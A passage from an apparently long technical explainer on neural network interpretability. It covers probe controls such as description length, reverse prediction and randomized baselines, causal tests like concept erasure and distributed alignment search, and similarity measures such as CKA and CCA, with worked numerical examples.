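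| 2 labels | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 labels | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| Total | | 2.94 | | 6.95 |

Sending all eight labels without a probe would take 8 bits. A probe trained on thousands of examples might be equally accurate on both properties, but the code is shorter for the easy one because the probe learns it from less data.

Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

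L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights, and training then produces a distribution β that fits the labels. The first term measures how far β is from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights come from β. A weight that can be imprecise without harming the predictions takes few bits to encode, and training removes hidden units whose weights take more bits than they save on the labels.

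Both codes distinguished real tags from random ones where accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. On the first recurrent layer, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

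They also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy on the first recurrent layer dropped only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The online code was shorter for the trained network on all seven tasks, including finding names and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was also shorter for the trained network in 13 of the 14 combinations of task and layer.

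Description length answers the information-theoretic objection by measuring something that training changes. It still depends on the probe design and training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on. A property with a short code is easy for that kind of probe to learn, but the network's own later layers may not be able to extract it as easily.

### Random networks and reverse prediction

A control can randomize either the labels or the network. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, conclude that the two controls are equivalent for choosing a probe. The controls are less interchangeable for judging a network, because only randomizing the network measures how high a probe would score if the network were untrained.

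A linear probe can score close to perfectly even on a wide random network, because the network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) therefore argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is only one of countless things that a weighted sum could extract.

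To tell these apart, they run the prediction in both directions. Forward prediction is ordinary probing, which predicts the property z from the activation f. Reverse prediction fits a linear map from the property to the activation. Both use R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For reverse prediction,

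R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f − average f‖²

where W and μ are the fitted weights and constant. Suppose an activation has ten numbers. Two are exactly the properties of interest, and the other eight are unrelated to them but vary just as much. A linear probe recovers both properties perfectly, so forward R² is 1. The two properties can predict only two of the ten numbers, so reverse R² is 0.2.

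Kutluozen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. They drew pairs of numbers at random from a square, converted each pair into 256 cosine waves with random frequencies, and fed the waves into a network with one hidden layer. Some networks kept their random weights. Others learned to output the original pair, some with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and some without. The table shows the results for a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

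| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | close to 1 | about 0.2 |

The random network's forward score was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Only reverse prediction distinguishes the three networks. Weight decay probably has its effect because the output layer needs large weights to read a pair of numbers that varies only slightly. A penalty on large weights pushes the network to encode the pair along the directions in which its activations vary most. Two networks can therefore perform the same task equally well but organize their activations quite differently.

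The team then tested six pretrained vision transformers on drawings of four people and two animals, whose positions gave twelve numbers to predict. One of them, a version of Meta's DINOv3, had a forward R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a tuned penalty, so an untuned probe can make a baseline look much weaker than it is. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one. All six pretrained models had a higher reverse R² than their random versions, by 0.145 to 0.235.

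Even the pretrained networks' reverse scores look low, partly because twelve numbers can account for at most the variance along the twelve directions in which the 768-dimensional activations vary most. For DINOv3 on one of the two drawing styles, this maximum was 0.61. The pretrained network reached 35% of it and the random network 5%. The pattern was similar for photographs of faces, but on two benchmarks of simple objects, pretraining raised forward R² and lowered reverse R². The random networks' activations varied along only a few directions on those benchmarks, which left less variance unrelated to the properties. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward scores and lower reverse scores, so a low reverse score does not mean that a model has learned the property badly.

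Kutluozen and colleagues add that a property can score low even if the network encodes it faithfully, because the encoding may be curved. Suppose the activations consist only of the weekday circle from the previous section, with seven evenly spaced points, and a researcher predicts them from the day's number, 1 to 7. A straight line explains only a third of the variance, so reverse R² is 0.33, although the activations contain nothing but the day. Treating the days as seven separate categories would raise reverse R² to 1, so the score depends on how the researcher writes down the property. Reverse prediction also gives little weight to properties that a network encodes along directions of low variance. A low score is evidence against the specific claim that the property dominates the activations in a linear form.

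### Correlated properties

A probe may predict one property by detecting another that usually accompanies it. For example, most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting the words themselves. Comparing scores between properties does not rule this out. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so these figures do not show that the speaker matters more to the model.

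The proposed solution, the encoding probe, also predicts activations from properties, but it uses many at once. The researchers fit a regression on every property of the input they can measure, such as acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and word meaning. They record the unexplained variance (1 − R²), then remove one property, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises.

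Suppose that all the properties together leave 40% of the variance unexplained. Removing only word meaning raises this to 60%, and removing only grammar raises it to 45%. Grammar then explains 5% of the total variance that the other properties cannot. If removing grammar had left the figure at 40%, the other properties would already explain everything that grammar can, even if a probe could decode grammar accurately.

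In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing grammar or word meaning from the encoding regression raised the unexplained variance, and removing word meaning raised it more. This is evidence against the idea that probes for grammar succeed only because they detect words. In the top layers of a version of wav2vec2 trained to recognize speakers, probes could still identify speech sounds with better than baseline accuracy. But removing speech sounds from the regression barely changed the unexplained variance in those layers, while removing the speaker raised it almost to 100%. Speech sounds were therefore decodable but accounted for a negligible share of the variance in the activations.

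The size of a contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe the property. Shen and colleagues described word meaning with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the number they used for acoustics, the contribution of word meaning fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than rankings of different properties within a model. The method controls only for properties the researchers thought to include, and a linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships.

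### False positives and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error in a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and several of the correlations pass the usual 5% significance threshold. In a study with 600 tests like these, about 30 would pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes this problem, but it does not help when a random network's score really is above chance. In that case,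 the trained network's score needs to be compared with that of a random network.

The paper proposes a test for this case. The researcher creates B randomized versions of the network, trains the same kind of probe on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained network:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomized networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

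With 100 randomized networks and 1,000 sentences, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomized networks at any layer. This is probably because the probes used the average activation of each text. Even random layers give different words different vectors, so the average preserves much of the information about which words occur, and in film reviews the words alone are a good guide to sentiment. BERT's advantage over the randomized networks did grow in the later layers, so with this sample size the result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

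For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers score higher than probes on the randomized networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after random processing, so the test measures what training adds.

What the test can show depends on which parts of the network are randomized. In one experiment, the paper used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The R² was about 0.45 for the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The final trained layers scored significantly higher than the random ones. The model's layers therefore add geographical structure, but much of what a probe finds is already in the word vectors. Randomizing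 the word vectors as well would have hidden their contribution.

The paper argues more broadly that several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well. The two probes in the previous section, which had the same AUROC but different directions, are a small example. In such cases, the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method happened to return. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

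### What a sound probing study reports

Most of these checks reuse saved activations or need only extra forward passes through the network, so they cost far less than training a model. Which ones matter most depends on the claim, but a reader should expect to find:

- The score on held-out examples, with its variation across resampled data and random seeds, and the number of layers, properties and probe designs the researchers tried. If they report only the best of many, they should correct for the number of tests.
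- The same probe's accuracy on a control task, given next to the real accuracy. Selectivity alone hides whether both are high or both are low.
- The score on randomized versions of the network, with the probe tuned separately for each, and a statement of which weights the researchers randomized.
- The score from simpler inputs, such as context-free word vectors, when the claim is that the network computes the property from context.
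- A description length, or at least a curve of accuracy against the number of training examples, when the claim is that the property is easy to extract.
- The properties most likely to accompany the target, and how the study controlled for them, by matching examples or with an encoding probe.
- Reverse R² and its ceiling, when the claim is that the property is a main axis of the representation, with the exact form in which the researchers wrote down the property.
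- The scope of the conclusion. None of these checks can show that the network uses the property.

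## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read. A probe's score shows that information is present in the activations, but networks also encode properties that don't affect their output. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change it inside the network and measure the effect on the output. They can shift activations along a concept's direction, erase the direction, or replace its value with the value from another input. They can also search for a direction along which replacing the value changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

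### Networks encode properties their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, where a network decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From the 392,702 training pairs in a standard dataset, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full dataset. They then trained probes for tense on separate sentences in both tenses.

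In one recurrent network, which averages its activations over the words, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's accuracy at telling singular from plural subjects was similar after the two kinds of training (78.8% and 79.5%). Memorization does not explain these results, because the words that carried tense or number in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set.

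Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. On the full dataset, replacing them with random starting vectors lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, past-tense training gave nearly the same score as ordinary training, and both were above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to show that a network can retain irrelevant information. The network received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random later position, where it had no effect on the correct answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with lower-dimensional activations solved the task equally well, but the c was harder to decode from them, so spare capacity may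 be one reason why irrelevant information survives. These were small recurrent networks rather than transformers, but they show that a network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode.

### Concept activation vectors

Gradient-based attribution measures how sensitive an output is to each input pixel or word. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied the same calculation to a probe's direction. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive an image classifier's output is to a concept such as stripes.

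The analyst first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1. For each picture x of a zebra, the analyst then computes the derivative of the zebra logit along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into the logit. If v is (0.89, 0.45) and the gradient at one picture is (1, −0.5), then S is about 0.67, so steering the activation by a small amount, 0.1 along v, would raise the logit by about 0.067. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

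Any set of pictures yields a vector, but its direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, each time against a new set of random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected the concept "dotted" for zebras even though it had a high score.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The share of wrong captions differed between the networks. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw pixel attribution maps for two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

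TCAV can also help explain errors. A model that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV gave a type of aneurysm typical of more severe cases a fairly high score for the mild grade, which fits this error.

A high score means that a small push along the concept's direction would raise the output for most inputs of that class. It does not show how much the concept matters, because the score counts only the sign of S, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. It also does not show that the concept varies enough between real inputs to affect any decision. A score near 0.5 is only weak evidence that the network does not use the concept, because the concept may raise the output for half of the inputs and lower it for the rest, or the network may respond only to changes too large for a derivative to capture.

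### Erasing a concept

If a model relies on a concept, removing it should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the directions that probes had found. To remove a direction w from an activation h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For h = (3, 2) and w = (2, 1), w·h = 8 and w·w = 5. Then h′ = (3, 2) − (8/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.2, 0.4), and w·h′ = 2 × (−0.2) + 0.4 = 0. Every other activation also has a dot product of 0 with w after the same operation, so the original probe gives the same output for all of them.

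However, a new probe may still succeed after the first probe's direction is removed. In the worked example on building a probe, the positive activations were (2, 1) and (3, 2), the negative ones were (0, 1) and (1, 0), and logistic regression approached the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves the positives with an average of (0.5, −0.5) and the negatives with an average of (0, 0), so another linear probe can still partly separate them. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on what is left, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round would remove (1, −1) and turn all four activations into (0, 0), erasing all other information along with the concept.

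Two controls address this risk. The first removes the same number of random directions, and the concept counts as important only if erasing it does more damage. The second gives the true labels back to the model and retrains the layers that follow. If the labels restore performance, the missing concept can account for the damage.

The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The model's task was to predict each word. Because it could see the word, it was right 94% of the time before any erasure.

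| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
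| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that comes from always guessing the more common label, but erasing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

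The damage also varied by part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and erased information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information in them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For grammatical relations and the 45 tags, random removal did more damage than erasing the property, so by the method's own standard those two runs gave no evidence that the model uses either property.

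A follow-up experiment used mean projection, which removes only one direction per class. That direction is the difference between the class's average activation and the average of the others. Erasing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. All three properties passed both controls. The model does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment came from removing other information along with them.

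### Erasing as little as possible

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why mean projection works. If all classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activations, as measured by any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimizes. Conversely, if no linear classifier can do better, the averages must be equal.

In the small example, the mean difference is (2, 1). Removing that direction leaves the positives at (0, 0) and (−0.2, 0.4) and the negatives at (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.4). Both classes now average (−0.1, 0.2), but all four points lie on one line, with the positives between the negatives. A nonlinear probe that looks for middle values would separate the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erased activations with nonlinear predictors as well. It adds that a linear score may still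 have an AUROC above 0.5, because the theorem covers average loss, not ranking.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For (3, 2), the result is (1.4, 1.2). The result's score along (2, 1) is 4, the average of the four original scores, whereas plain projection sets the score to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same if the activations have an average of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

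LEACE removes so little other information that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions did not change it. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech. Some of LEACE's results may also overestimate this reliance. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token has a loss of 2.66, and a model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do better than that.

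If erasing a concept does more damage than removing random directions, and restoring the true labels repairs that damage, the output depends on something in the erased directions. This may be the concept itself or a property correlated with it. For example, a word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence.

If erasing a concept leaves the output the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy. The copy may be nonlinear or stored at another token, and later layers may be able to recompute what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The model may also have used the information in an earlier layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer had no effect, but erasing them from the middle layers lowered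 accuracy when words were masked.

### Patching one direction between inputs

Erasure predicts only that the model will get worse, and a damaged model can get worse for many reasons. Subspace patching allows a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the model on inputs A and B, and gives B's activation the score that A's activation has along a direction v of length 1:

h(patched) = h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v

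Let A's activation be (3, 2), B's be (1, 0), and v point along (2, 1). The patched activation is (3.4, 1.2). Its dot product with (2, 1) is 8, like A's, and its component perpendicular to (2, 1) equals B's. If the direction encodes sentiment and the model uses it, a negative review patched this way should get a positive verdict. The earlier patch along the sentiment direction in the film-review circuit was of this kind.

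If the output changes as predicted, setting this direction to A's value is enough to produce the change. This does not show that the model normally relies on the direction, partly because A's score may never occur with the rest of B's activation on real text. If the output does not change, the information may be spread over more directions or tokens than the researcher patched, or later components may have compensated.

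### Distributed alignment search

The model's later layers may not use the direction that best predicts a concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore chooses a direction, or a subspace of several directions, by its effect on the model's output. DAS is part of the causal abstraction framework, which treats a simple algorithm as a valid description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

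A common test case uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", which GPT-2 small usually completes with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". The researcher begins by stating a causal model in which the network determines whether the repeated name came first or second, and then outputs the name in the other position.

DAS then uses pairs of inputs. In the sentence above, the repeated name, John, came second. In its partner, which begins "When John and Mary went", John comes first. If the variable in the first sentence took its value from the partner, the causal model would output the second name, "John". DAS adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along v makes the network produce the outputs that the causal model predicts. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the network and the causal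 model agree.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied DAS to this task and reached about 70% with a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0). Their team had earlier reached about 85% with a larger model on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike the training data.

High accuracy on new inputs means that the subspace behaves like the stated variable under the interventions tested. It does not exclude other causal models that make the same predictions. Low accuracy can mean that the causal model is wrong, that the variable is elsewhere, or that it needs a larger subspace. Wu and colleagues found an example of the last problem when they searched the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time. Each head scored 0%, but their combined output scored 48%.

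### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Because DAS optimizes for an effect on the output, it may create a mechanism instead of finding one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

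Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. Instead, the patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and uses it to activate the dormant second unit.

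Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for name position in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier circuit analysis had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction shrank to 13.5% when they removed the component of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference for the correct name. DAS could find such a direction even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

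In the residual stream, by contrast, the direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually switched to the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% without the component that the most relevant later heads do not use.

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers partly ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected component. In the toy network, even the third unit's direction has such a component. If we remove it and repeat the patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8, so the unit that carries the signal would fail the test.

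This calculation depends on the length of the remaining component. If that component is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the patch gives the full output of 5, but so does the same patch for the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network therefore does not show that the test can tell the two cases apart. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, and that these have different functions.

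The two teams also disagree about how to interpret the measurements. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a change in the model's preference can look large even if its prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the prediction.

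Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger version of GPT-2 that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. The matching causal model is therefore just "return the other answer", and the direction would probably fail on any other fact.

The two sides disagree partly about what to call an "illusion", but both find that name position is in the residual stream after layer 8 and that the MLP direction is weak. The MLP result is still a sound warning, because a method that succeeds with random weights cannot by itself show what the trained weights do. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token must pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and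 testing on separate ones.

### How flexible may the alignment be?

DAS looks only for linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of the causal model, to be any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under reasonable assumptions, such unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about the network from a perfect alignment found this way.

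Like an unlimited probe, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but a linear map misses any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits less well and a complex one that fits better. Causal tests therefore still require an assumption about how networks encode information.

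The linear assumption does not hold in every network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. One team also reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but later work disputes this. According to the paper, there is no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circles for weekdays and months are not exceptions, since a linear map can find them. The lack of known cases supports the use of linear maps, but researchers have searched mostly with linear methods, which would have missed many exceptions.

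## How can whole representations be compared across layers and models?

Researchers compare whole representations by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how similarly the networks organize them. Unlike probing and the causal tests in the previous section, which examine one chosen concept, a similarity measure summarizes all the activations at a layer in one number and needs no labels. That number depends heavily on which differences between the networks the measure ignores.

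### Which differences should a measure ignore?

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. The hundredth number in one network's activation has no particular relation to the hundredth in another's. Training starts from random weights, so two networks can learn the same features but assign them to different neurons or mix them differently. The layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

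Suppose network A gives two inputs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), while network B gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). All four numbers differ, but B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees. The two activations are equally far apart in both networks, and B's next layer can produce the same output as A's if its weights are rotated in the same way.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) discusses three kinds of change that a similarity measure might ignore. A rotation (here including reflections and reorderings of the neurons) preserves all distances and angles. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as another linear map can reverse it.

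Kornblith and colleagues recommend that a comparison ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not stretching, even though the next layer can undo all three by adjusting its weights. Stretching affects how a network learns, because gradient descent makes the fastest progress along the directions in which activations vary most. Networks with different random starting weights also tend to share these directions, and a measure that ignores stretching treats agreement in them the same as agreement in minor ones.

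### Comparing pairs of inputs

Neuroscientists face the same problem, since no neuron in a monkey's brain has an exact counterpart in a human's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids matching neurons by comparing the relations between responses to different inputs. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and measures, within each system, how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. This produces a table of dissimilarities for each system, and the correlation between the two tables is the similarity score. Neuroscientists have used RSA to compare brain areas, individuals and species, as well as brains with artificial networks.

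Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, compares dot products between inputs instead of dissimilarities. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each neuron's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as a measure of the angle between the two networks' tables of dot products.

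In the simplest case, each network has one neuron. Let the first network's activations for three inputs be x = (−1, 0, 1).

| Second network | YᵀX | XᵀX | YᵀY | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 / (2 × 8) = 1 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 / (2 × 6) = 0 |

The first comparison gives 1 because doubling every activation is uniform scaling. The second gives 0, even though (1, −2, 1) is exactly 3x² − 2, because linear CKA detects only linear relations. A score of 0 therefore does not mean that two representations are unrelated.

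RSA gives a different result for the second comparison. The distances between the three pairs of inputs are 1, 2 and 1 in the first network and 3, 0 and 3 in the second, so their correlation is −1. The two inputs that are farthest apart in the first network have identical representations in the second. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions, but the usual versions can give different results even on three inputs.

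### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one network's neurons and the weighted sum of another's that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average correlation. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change the score. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) describes this as an advantage, because a layer's activations typically pass through such a map before the network uses them.

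The disadvantage is that CCA needs many more inputs than neurons. For example, two networks might each have two neurons and receive the same three inputs. With a = (−1, 0, 1) and b = (1, −2, 1), suppose the first network's neurons respond with 10a and b, and the second's with a and 10b. The networks respond most strongly to different properties of the inputs, and CKA is only 0.03. CCA is 1, because a linear map converts one pair of neurons into the other. CCA would be 1 for almost any two neurons in each network, since three inputs are too few to distinguish them. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps has this problem once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

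SVCCA (singular vector CCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces the problem by first keeping only the main directions of variation in each network, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. It still counts the directions it keeps equally, however little variance each explains.

| Measure | What it compares | Ignores rotation and uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
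|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Dissimilarities between inputs | Yes, with Euclidean or cosine distance | No |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Yes | No |
| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of neurons | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping minor directions | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |

### Random restarts, depth and width

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for predicting one layer from the other by linear regression, and 9.9% and 15.1% for two versions of SVCCA. The choice of measure mattered much less for transformers, in which all layers have the same width, and every measure did clearly better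 than chance.

This test shows that matching layers are more similar to each other than to other layers, but they can still differ. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 neurons, the networks' representations were similar along only about ten directions. The networks sorted pictures into ten classes, so much of this similarity may come from the class labels.

CKA also revealed when a network was too deep. Doubling the depth of one design improved its accuracy, but making it eight times as deep lowered its accuracy. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes confirmed that these layers contributed little, since the probes' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

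As width increased, networks became more similar to one another and CKA approached 1, first in the early layers. Networks trained on different image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also had similar early layers, which were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

Other measures do not always support such conclusions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that popular measures often disagree, even about whether networks trained from different random initializations learn similar representations.

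### Outliers and chance similarity

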